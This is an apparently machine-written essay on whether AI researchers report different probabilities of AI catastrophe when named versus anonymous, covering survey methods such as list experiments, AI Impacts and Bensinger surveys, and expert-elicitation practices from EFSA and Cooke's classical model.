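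*Item Sum Double-List Technique* (2018) describes a variant that handles quantities. In the basic version, one group reports a harmless number, such as hours spent in meetings last week, and the other reports the sum of that number and their probability of catastrophe in percent. If the averages are 12 and 21, the average catastrophe probability is 9 percent. But this gives only the mean, which a few very high answers can dominate.

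### How much do people hide?

List experiments would be worth their drawbacks if direct questions were badly wrong. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared the results of 30 years of published and unpublished list experiments with those of direct questions. The gaps were typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and in some areas close to zero.

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a later note, gives corrected figures. Where researchers expected people to under-report something, estimates from direct questions were on average 3.5 percentage points lower than those from list experiments. For vote selling, they were about 8 points lower. For support for authoritarian governments, they were about 14 points higher, and those respondents may have had real reason to fear who was listening.

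Blair and colleagues also calculate how wrong a direct question has to be before a list experiment is more accurate overall, despite its extra noise. According to the corrected figures, the direct question has to be wrong by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 participants, and by more than 3.9 with 2,000. The error would have to be far larger in a typical expert survey, which has many fewer participants.

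These comparisons treat the list experiment's estimate as the truth, which has support in some cases. Holbrook and Krosnick's *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* found that a list experiment in a national telephone survey lowered the share of people claiming to have voted, which direct questions usually overstate. But if list experiments also miss some of what people hide, the true gaps are larger than Blair and colleagues' figures.

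Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, relied on studies that checked each person's answer against a record. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85 percent of tax evaders denied evading tax. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that list experiments and randomised response sometimes fail to make answers more accurate, because the format confuses people or makes the topic seem more sensitive.

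Even highly educated people can find these formats confusing. Jerke and colleagues interviewed 19 academics who had tried three of them, and 17 could clearly repeat the instructions, but many didn't understand why the format protected them. Jerke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a substantial share of respondents suspected a trick that would let researchers work out their answers. Respondents don't have to rely on a researcher's promise when these methods are used, but they still have to believe that the math protects them.

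### Embarrassing for whom?

Nearly everyone finds it embarrassing to admit to cheating or tax evasion, but whether a probability is embarrassing to state depends on who is listening. Blair and colleagues argue that a question's sensitivity leads a respondent to misreport only if she has some person or group in mind, thinks they could learn or guess her answer, believes they prefer a particular answer, and expects to suffer in some way for giving a different one.

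Marta's answer to the newspaper meets all four conditions. She has people in the tourist trade in mind, and they can read the paper, want a low number, and can make her life unpleasant. If she gives her number on an unsigned form among hundreds of others, they can't tell which answer is hers. The second condition then fails, and Blair and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect her to shade it. The condition may still hold if the form also asks for her employer, age and speciality, since these could identify her. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that a postal code, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans.

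The third condition is the difficult one for AI researchers because different audiences prefer different numbers. A researcher at a company that sells AI systems might expect her managers to dislike a high probability of catastrophe. Someone whose colleagues and funders work on preventing catastrophe might find a low one harder to defend. A third may work among people who consider any number unscientific, and may skip the question because giving any answer would be embarrassing. These examples apply the theory to AI researchers, whom Blair and colleagues did not study.

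If some experts feel pressure to understate their probabilities and others feel pressure to overstate them, the distortions can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose 1,000 researchers divide equally into a group where high numbers are embarrassing and a group where low ones are, and 40 percent of each group privately put the probability above 10 percent. Asked directly, 30 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second say so. The overall figure is 40 percent, a list experiment also gives about 40, and the organiser wrongly concludes that nobody is hiding their view. She could analyse the groups separately, but with 500 people in each, the list experiment's margin of error would be about 18 points, too wide to detect a 10-point distortion.

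Even perfect anonymity can't remove every motive to distort an answer. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish fear of material consequences and of other people's judgment from the wish to think well of oneself, which persists when nobody is watching. A researcher who has spent ten years building AI systems may not want to admit, even to herself, that she thinks they could be disastrous.

Blair and colleagues also assume that each respondent has a true answer to hide. That assumption is reasonable for cheating, and probably for Marta, who has thought about her volcano for twenty years. But many AI researchers may never have settled on a probability of catastrophe before a survey asks for one. Anonymity can't make those researchers more candid, because they have no answer to hide, but it can still make them less careful in choosing a number.

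## Do AI researchers give different catastrophe probabilities under their own names?

AI researchers state catastrophe probabilities under their own names in interviews and on social media, and without their names in surveys. The two sets of numbers differ, but so do the people and the questions, so a simple comparison can't show how much attribution matters.

### Who can link an answer to a person?

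AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team contacts each researcher individually, sends reminders and pays respondents about $50. The team must therefore know who took part. Grace says she recognises a very small fraction of the names, but she doesn't discuss whether anyone on the team can match a name to particular answers. Respondents are anonymous to the public and to one another, but a cautious one might assume that AI Impacts could look up the probability they gave.

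The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A Greek article on Insider.gr, based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how the institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for measurable predictions about AI, and later checks their accuracy. To do so, it has to link each panellist's answers over time, at least through a code. In 2022 the institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters worked in teams, read one another's numbers and arguments, and tried to change one another's minds. Part of the reward came from reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will say.

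Researchers who give a number to a journalist or post it online have no anonymity from anyone, including their employers.

### Ten percent of what?

The figures that people quote most often answer different questions.

| Who answered | What the probability covers | Answer | Published with names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% | No |
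| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | No |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | No |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | No |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% | Yes |
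| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Yes |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The question in the table asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024. The summit's attendees were leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, so they were much more likely than an average AI researcher to work on preventing a catastrophe.

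*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes Hubinger as head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic. He and the median researcher in the December 2024 survey both put the risk at around 10 percent, but his estimate covered ten years and the researchers' covered all of the future. A 10 percent risk in every decade would add up to about 54 percent by 2100. Hubinger may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years, but his estimate still implies much more alarm than the survey's median.

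Newspapers can make the comparison harder by misreporting who gave an estimate and what period it covers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". But the article's opening summary attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which had just over four years left.

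The probabilities experts state depend on the definition of catastrophe as well as the deadline. The AI experts in the persuasion tournament gave a median of 3 percent for extinction by 2100, but 12 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so an event could qualify while leaving nearly everyone on Earth unharmed.

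Some numbers that look like the probability of an event are estimates of what experts will say about it. LEAP asked its panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had developed in line with a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report first presented this as a probability, but the institute changed the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that nobody had asked the panellists for one. An expert who was certain that AI would progress slowly would still answer 25 percent if she was sure that a quarter of the panel would call it rapid.

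Even the answers to AI Impacts' repeated question need careful interpretation. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Many people answer with round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to the next. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been lower and newspapers would not have reported a doubling. The answers also vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

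### Bensinger's survey

The most direct discussion of whether AI researchers hide high estimates followed a small survey that Rob Bensinger ran in May 2021. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. He had suggested in an online argument that people feel pressure not to state high probabilities in public. He then sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and the funder Open Philanthropy, and 44 answered.

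In two questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because of a lack of technical safety research and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, and the means were about 30 and 40. Bensinger deleted the respondents' names before he published the answers, so the respondents were anonymous to readers but not to him.

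One commenter compared the results with a database of about 15 earlier estimates, most of them from people at the same organisations. The commenter had expected the survey to rank near the middle, but it came out roughly fourth highest. Well-known researchers such as Toby Ord and Paul Christiano had published lower numbers, though two named people had published higher ones. Another commenter had predicted a mean of 18 percent for the first question. In *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), where people guessed the results in advance, one participant predicted a mean of 14 percent. These people followed the field closely but expected their colleagues to be much less worried than the survey showed.

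That is what one would see if worried researchers kept quiet. If they did, Bensinger should still have been well placed to know their views, because he had talked to people at these organisations for years. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five of them would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim close to his first question. In the survey, 11 out of 19 (58 percent) did, so his guess was too high, although some insiders had guessed too low.

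One commenter recalled unintentionally giving uncharacteristically low probabilities in two conversations about how soon transformative AI would arrive, with people who might be put off by high ones. The commenter had also felt uneasy about answering 65 percent in an earlier survey, expecting many respected colleagues to say 10, but gave the true number anyway. This is one person's recollection, and the conversations were about timing rather than catastrophe. But people rarely admit to shading a number, and the commenter gave the low probabilities in private conversation rather than in print.

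### Why anonymity may not explain the result

If anonymity had brought out the high numbers, other anonymised surveys should have produced them too. Commenters pointed to three earlier ones, all with lower probabilities. One dated from 2008, and another was AI Impacts' first survey, whose respondents were ordinary AI researchers rather than specialists in catastrophic risk. The third was a better comparison because many of the 135 researchers its organisers contacted worked at the same organisations. The 75 who answered gave a median probability of 10 percent and a mean of 23 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers.

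The two surveys differed in other ways. Bensinger asked respondents to write in a number, while the other organisers gave them a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90. Such a list can make low answers look normal. Respondents may also have known that Bensinger thought the risk was high. Since he could see their names, people who wanted his good opinion had some reason to give higher numbers.

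MIRI staff were also more common in Bensinger's sample, making up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. They gave a mean of 80 percent on his second question, and without them the overall mean would have been about 35 percent instead of 40.

The 17 people who left the employer question blank gave a mean of about 45 percent on the second question, while people who named an employer other than MIRI gave about 28 percent. People with high estimates may have preferred to be harder to identify, but some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. If five of them did, and answered like the people who named MIRI, the other twelve would average about 30 percent, which is hardly different from 28. That is possible, since Bensinger had invited 17 MIRI staff.

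The result could also have been different if everyone had answered. If the 73 people who didn't respond all believed 10 percent, the average among everyone invited would have been about 21 percent, compared with 40 percent among those who answered. The wording of the questions would have mattered too. One respondent who answered 50 percent to the second question added that the answer would be closer to 15 percent on a narrower reading.

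The commenter who first raised the counter-evidence ended up puzzled, but suspected a mixture of chance, Bensinger's influence, and public estimates that came mostly from optimists. That explanation seems about right. The two anonymised surveys of overlapping groups had medians of 30 and 10 percent, a difference at least as large as the one attribution was supposed to explain.

### Lowering a number to allow for other people

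Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has explained why he states a lower probability of catastrophe than his personal estimate. In a 2024 talk, he said he personally thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was above 50 percent, but he didn't normally say so because other people thought it was lower. Once he took account of the opinions of everyone he knew, he said, 10 to 20 percent seemed plausible.

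Researchers who discuss these numbers distinguish between an independent impression, which someone reaches through their own reasoning, and an all-things-considered belief, which also takes into account what other informed people think. The participant in Bensinger's survey who predicted a mean of 14 percent, for example, gave a personal estimate of about 4 percent and labelled it an all-things-considered belief.

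Hinton's adjustment could be honest. In the earlier example, Marta gave equal weight to evidence of 50 percent and a consensus of 5 percent, and honestly forecast 19 percent. The 2023 median among AI researchers was also 5 percent, so Hinton would have reached roughly his public number by giving equal weight to his own judgment and theirs. He would be herding only if he went lower than he thought his colleagues' opinions justified, and outsiders can't tell whether he did.

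However, a survey of adjusted numbers counts the consensus many times, like the average of the ten volcanologists' forecasts, and this can make estimates drift upwards from one survey to the next. Suppose ten researchers each have an independent impression of 50 percent and believe the consensus is 5 percent. All ten report 19 percent, and a newspaper announces that experts agree on 19. If they adjust to the new consensus the following year, they report about 32 percent, although none of them has learned anything new about AI. A rise in published estimates could come partly from people who had always been worried and were slowly discovering that their colleagues were too. This can't fully explain any actual rise, because researchers don't all start from the same impression and AI changed a great deal between surveys.

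An organiser could avoid the problem by asking for both numbers. A reader who commented on Bensinger's results suggested this and expected the all-things-considered numbers to be closer together.

Hinton's statement in September 2026 is harder to interpret because he was responding to a number already in the news. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, in the same week that an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off a debate about such odds. He also said nobody knew how to estimate it. He might have answered 5 or 30 percent if the interviewer had asked for his own number.

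### Sounding sensible and sounding alarmed

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He claimed that executives there "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is the most specific public allegation that AI leaders soften what they say in public. But Coxon was leaving in protest, and he was describing tone rather than numbers. An executive could tell a colleague and a reporter that the risk is 10 percent, but sound frightened to the colleague and calm to the reporter.

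Bensinger offered several reasons why worried people might stay vague or silent. They might sound like cranks if they called a danger likely, but like careful scientists if they called it unlikely but worth attention. Stating a high probability could start a panic or get them accused of starting one. It could also push governments into badly designed rules or encourage companies to race one another. They would also have to spend more time defending a view the further it was from what most educated people assume. He thought a similar reluctance had led scientists and institutions to understate the danger of Covid in early 2020.

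The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe AI risks, which can be hard, according to its introduction. Its single sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it is much less conspicuous than publishing a probability, because hundreds of others have signed the same words and nobody has to defend a number. But people who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 60 percent could both sign it, so a signature reveals little about the probability a signer would give.

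Some named statements are also vague. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another leading safety researcher, supported Coxon's warning in September 2026 by saying that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" sets a minimum, but it is consistent with a belief of either 11 percent or 80 percent.

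Alarming statements can bring rewards too. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply made headlines around the world, whereas a researcher who posted that she put the risk at 2 percent would have had little chance of an interview that week. Coxon felt he had to say that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", presumably because sceptics suspect AI companies of calling their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, gives no percentage. Its title is a conditional prediction that expresses no doubt, and audiences tend to remember such claims.

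An employer's interests may also affect forecasts differently depending on the question. Portfolio reports that the median expert on LEAP expects much less progress in AI than the leaders of the main AI companies do. Company leaders have a reason to predict rapid progress, because such predictions attract investors and staff. But they have also seen unreleased systems, and people who expect slow progress rarely start AI companies. Either of these could produce the gap even if no leader exaggerates. Stating a high probability of catastrophe is less useful to a company because it invites regulation. If leaders do shade their statements, they may overstate how fast AI will advance and understate how dangerous it is, so comparisons of named and unnamed forecasts should treat the two questions separately.

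### Who speaks at all

Public and private numbers can differ even if nobody misreports. Suppose half of a field puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent and the other half at 30 percent, so the average belief is 17.5 percent. The table shows what the public would hear in four situations.

| | Those who believe 5% | Those who believe 30% | Average the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks honestly | All say 5% | All say 30% | 17.5% |
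| Worried people keep quiet | 40% speak, and say 5% | 10% speak, and say 30% | 10% |
| Worried people shade | All say 5% | All say 15% | 10% |
| Calm people keep quiet | 10% speak, and say 5% | 40% speak, and say 30% | 25% |

In the second row, the less worried half supplies four-fifths of the public estimates, so the average falls to 10 percent even though every estimate is sincere. In the third row, everyone gives a public estimate, but the more worried half states 15 percent instead of 30, and the average is again 10 percent. An anonymous survey that everyone answered honestly would give 17.5 percent in both cases, so comparing the public and anonymous averages wouldn't show whether researchers had understated their probabilities or stayed silent.

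The two explanations call for different remedies. If researchers shade their public numbers, a government could correct for it by trusting named numbers less. If worried researchers keep quiet, each named number is accurate and the government needs to find the people who stayed silent. The organiser could learn more by comparing each researcher's public and confidential numbers. She could also look at the distribution of public numbers, which would include some estimates of 30 percent in the second row and none in the third. Real beliefs don't fall into two neat groups, though, so the distributions would be harder to tell apart in practice.

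Selection can change averages much more than most people would expect shading to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a talk at Harvard University, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the talk, their average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The audience weren't AI researchers, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years had passed. But people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are likely to be worried about it already, and the same could be true of those who choose to give interviews about it.

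The people surveyed at the February 2026 summit were a selected group, since they had joined a field concerned with catastrophe, been invited and answered the survey. The published figures cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers shared. Sharing answers even without a name may feel risky to someone with an unusual view and a recognisable job. Those who refused may have been more or less worried than those who agreed.

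AI Impacts has worked hardest to limit this problem. Its survey invitation mentions "the future of AI progress" but not risks. In 2023, 15 percent of the people it contacted responded, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Women responded less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall results.

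Some researchers decline to take these surveys on principle. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined give a reason, and two of the twelve who gave one said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace thinks the share of non-respondents who feel this way could be 10 percent, though she doubts it is that high. Ten percent of non-respondents would be 8.5 percent of everyone invited in 2023. If all of them would have answered close to zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the median for everyone invited would be about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which AI Impacts reports was still 5 percent.

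So this kind of refusal doesn't distort the median unless the majority who didn't respond also differ from the people who answered, which remains possible. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. These researchers know the newest systems best, and anonymity might matter most to them because they probably have the most to lose from giving an unwelcome number.

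### People who refuse the question

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey in which the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave between 60 and 80 percent, so researchers will sometimes give a newspaper very high numbers. As colleagues, they may have influenced one another, and they shouldn't count as three independent opinions. Other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for it weak. A third group said that far too little was known to make an estimate.

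An average leaves out the experts who decline to estimate. If 10 experts say 70 percent, 20 say 1 percent and 20 refuse, the mean of the answers is 24 percent, the same as if only the 30 who answered had been asked. Attribution could easily change the number of refusals without changing any answer, because declining to estimate is the safest thing to do under one's own name. Some experts also sincerely think it is right to decline.

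Critics of AI Impacts go further and reject the exercise of asking AI researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, when their expertise is in building systems, and that people asked for a probability will give one whether or not it means anything. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other backers of campaigns about AI's existential risks, and that some researchers think this may have influenced how it framed the questions.

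Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone because funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She grants that the numbers are probably not reliable forecasts, but says the survey disproves the claim people used to make that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction. She also points out that governments rely on some guess about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate. Her defence supports the claim that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives much less support to multiplying the median by the value of a human life to work out how much to spend on safety.

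Another survey seems to contradict hers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, and concludes that they aren't especially concerned. Asked an open question about their main worry, only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. But a researcher can believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity's control over its future and still name misinformation first, because she expects misinformation to do harm this year. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, and 43 to 46 percent about misaligned or catastrophic AI.

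The two surveys also had different response rates. AI Impacts puts its rival's at 4 percent, against its own 15 percent in 2023.

Many respondents may have no settled belief, which is a bigger problem for the study of attribution than any of these criticisms. AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought about smarter-than-human machines only a little, or hardly at all, gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else, while those who had thought a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Grace correctly concludes from this that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't drive the result. But 5 percent may also be what people say about an alarming event they have never considered and don't want to rule out.

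The way a question is asked may easily change the probabilities people give. AI Impacts cites a study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after they had seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace notes that researchers have observed this only once, and doubts that people who answer 5 percent often mean a tiny fraction of a percent, since they would more naturally write 0 or 1. Even a much smaller effect of question format could hide any effect of answering under one's own name.

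### No experiment with names

None of these surveys, panels or lists randomly assigned AI researchers to answer with or without their names. Bensinger's respondents all answered under the same conditions, and the named estimates he compared them with came from other people answering other questions. The group who revised their AI 2027 forecasts in public never published private numbers alongside them. None of the surveys used a list experiment, which would probably need more AI researchers than have ever answered a single survey.

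Grace came closest to an experiment in 2022, when she varied the sender of the survey invitations rather than the respondents' anonymity. The invitations carried different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some carried none. The response rate was 8 to 9 percent for each of the logos. Grace was trying to raise the response rate, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, and doesn't present the result as a careful test. It suggests that the sender's identity had little effect on who took part, but it doesn't show whether the sender affected the probabilities they gave.

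## How should an elicitation decide who sees what?

People who run surveys and panels of AI researchers have to decide who will see the answers, with no experiment to guide them. Risk analysts in engineering, climate science and food safety have made that decision for decades, and they usually publish their experts' names without saying who gave which answer. They differ more over whether to score the experts and what the experts should learn about one another.

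### Names in the report, answers under codes

In the 1980s Roger Cooke and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed a method called the classical model. Analysts have used it to estimate, for example, how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear accident. The organisers interview each expert separately and ask for a low, a middle and a high value for each unknown quantity. The expert chooses the low and high values so that she sees a 90 percent chance of the truth lying between them.

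The organisers usually include 10 to 30 test questions whose answers they know, or soon will, and the expert doesn't. If the truth falls outside Marta's ranges on three or four of 20 test questions, she may just have been unlucky, but if it falls outside on ten, her ranges are too narrow. The organisers then average the experts' answers, giving the most weight to people whose ranges were both reliable and narrow, and none to people whose reliability falls below a cut-off.

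Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, recommend publishing the experts' names and employers but labelling the answers "expert 1", "expert 2" and so on. Anyone may read the experts' written reasons, but only peer reviewers may find out who gave which answer. They would give reviewers this access because they regard expert judgment as scientific data, which somebody must be able to check. They would withhold it from everyone else because experts may reasonably fear conflicts of interest, harassment or lawsuits. In Cooke and Goossens' hypothetical example, a toxicologist at a drug company replies, "if you want the company viewpoint, ask the president of the company", when he learns that his answers will appear beside his name.

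Outsiders can still use coded answers. The expert data from studies up to 2006 have been public since 2008, so other researchers can try different ways of combining them (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, also named their participants but did not reveal who had said what. Analysts often question experts separately, as in the classical model, because people may keep extreme views to themselves in a group.

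The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on food risks. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) calls for the elicitation report to list the experts but show their answers under neutral codes. EFSA argues that the public doesn't need to know how each expert performed, and that experts might refuse to take part, or answer differently, if companies or government departments could press them to justify their numbers. It also recognises that experts may be careless if they expect no consequences, but it doesn't say which danger is greater.

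Written reasons can still identify experts on a small panel, and Cooke and Goossens suggest using only about eight. If expert 4 mentions a gas sensor that only Marta operates, her colleagues will know that expert 4 is Marta. EFSA therefore tells organisers to leave out details such as the type of employer when they apply to only one or a few experts. Peer reviewers are also a problem, because in a field as small as Marta's a competent reviewer may well be her rival.

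### What panellists see of one another

The classical model elicits each expert's judgments separately, and Delphi lets experts exchange answers anonymously. The Sheffield method brings them together with a facilitator to share what they know and agree on a single probability distribution. EFSA values such meetings for the exchange of evidence, but warns that forceful people may dominate and that groups may become overconfident simply because they agreed.

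When a group has to agree, EFSA says the result should be what a neutral, intelligent observer would conclude after hearing everyone. Members don't have to believe it themselves. Marta can therefore accept 15 percent as a fair summary of the discussion while still believing 30, without pretending to be convinced or holding up the meeting. Her 30 will be on record only if the organisers also record individual judgments, as EFSA requires.

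In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the question, privately give a first estimate, discuss the estimates as a group, and then privately give a second one. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, by Hanea and Hemming, places it where Delphi, group consensus methods and mathematical averaging overlap. The nominal group technique also ends with a private step, and EFSA explains that social and political pressure is thought to do most harm at the end, when a group has to settle on an answer.

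For catastrophe probabilities, the IDEA order seems better than a meeting that ends in agreement. AI researchers' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and a government would learn more from seeing those estimates before and after discussion than from seeing a compromise.

### Scoring people on questions that do resolve

Test questions can partly substitute for the missing outcome. An organiser could ask AI researchers about things that will be known within six months, such as next spring's best score on a particular benchmark, and give more weight to the catastrophe probabilities of those who did well. Nobody outside the study would need to see how each researcher did. Cooke and Goossens, like EFSA, want experts to receive private feedback on their performance, so experts can be accountable for their results without publicity.

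The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. Cooke and Goossens wrote in 1999 that there was no direct proof of this, but they cited an experiment in which teachers at a technical college beat its students on technical questions but not on general knowledge. So the test questions at least need to come from the experts' own field. Even then, being good at forecasting a benchmark six months ahead may have little to do with being good at judging whether AI will end human control over the future.

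Scoring also protects honesty only on the questions that get scored. Any AI researcher can tell that the catastrophe question won't be scored, so she can answer benchmark questions carefully and candidly and still shade her probability of catastrophe, the estimate her employer worries about.

One version of the classical model could reward exaggeration. It bases an expert's weight on each question partly on how narrow her range is for that question, but her reliability score comes only from the test questions. On a question that never resolves, she could therefore gain influence by claiming more certainty than she has, without risking a result that counts against her.

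### Between a signature and full anonymity

Organisers can also choose rules that lie between publishing a signed number and collecting an untraceable one.

| Rule | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pseudonym that the expert keeps for years | Blame and praise under her real name | Looking consistent; making the pseudonym famous |
| Names published after a delay | Immediate headlines and complaints | Long-term reputation |
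| Reasons published without names | Being quoted | Preferring a number that is easy to defend |
| Answers known only to the researchers | The public's and colleagues' reactions | The opinions of the researchers and their funders |

Suppose Marta forecasts volcanic eruptions for years under the pseudonym Heron. Readers can look up Heron's record, which they can't do for "expert 4" in a single study, and tourism businesses can't complain to Marta because they don't know she is Heron. But organisers would have to allow only one pseudonym per person. Otherwise Marta could forecast a 5 percent chance of an eruption as Heron and 80 percent as Osprey, then claim only the forecast that turned out better.

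Publishing names after a delay works less well than it appears to. The members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee changed how they spoke even though the public would not read their words for five years. For catastrophe probabilities, a delay also creates a bias. People will read the names in 2036 only if there has been no extinction by then, so the experts who gave high numbers will look like alarmists. If there has been an extinction, nobody will be left to blame the experts who gave low numbers. A forecast that is scored only when nothing has happened scores best at zero. Forecasts published immediately have the same problem in the long run, but a promise to publish in ten years encourages experts to think about readers who will know that nothing happened. Marta's volcano forecast doesn't have this problem, because people will read it whether or not the volcano erupts.

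Publishing reasons without names preserves some of the care experts take when they have to explain themselves. EFSA's worked example of a Delphi study also separates the reasons from the numbers, by showing panellists a table of coded estimates beside an unlabelled list of reasons. Someone who recognises Marta's gas sensor in the list still doesn't learn that she said 30 percent. But this also means nobody can tell which evidence led to which estimate.

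EFSA also suggests that a Delphi organiser may label answers that show a clear vested interest. In a survey of AI researchers, a label such as "works for a company that sells AI systems" would show readers an incentive that anonymity normally hides. The label would identify nobody among hundreds of respondents, but it might identify someone on a panel of ten.

If only the researchers know who gave which answer, respondents have to trust them and may want to please them. For sensitive subjects, EFSA recommends hiring outsiders who are contractually bound to keep the answers confidential. These contractors could also destroy the list linking names to codes after the last round. This would make the answers anonymous from then on, but nobody could score the same people later.

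### Separating refusal from shading

To find out how much attribution changes the probabilities of catastrophe that experts state, an organiser would have to assign it at random. If half the invitations required names and the other half promised to identify people only by a code, the named group could give lower answers either because people understated their probabilities or because worried researchers declined to take part.

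The organiser could instead randomly assign names and codes only among people who have agreed to either, as the psychiatry journal did with its reviewers. Any difference between the groups would then come from what people said rather than who was in each group, but the researchers most afraid of being named would already have declined. If some participants withdrew on learning that their names would appear, the groups would again differ in who was in them. Participants who drew a code might also doubt the promise of anonymity, having just signed a form that allows publication.

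A design with two stages of random assignment can estimate both effects. The organiser first sends each expert one of three invitations at random. One promises a code instead of a name, one says that names will appear, and one says that a lottery will decide and that participants will learn the result before they answer. The organiser then draws the lottery. The lottery invitation also fits EFSA's rule for Delphi studies, that experts should know from the start how far the report will name them and should consent to it.

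The averages below are invented.

| Invitation | How the answers appear | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code promised | Code | 10% |
| Lottery | Code | 8% |
| Lottery | Name | 6% |
| Name required | Name | 6% |

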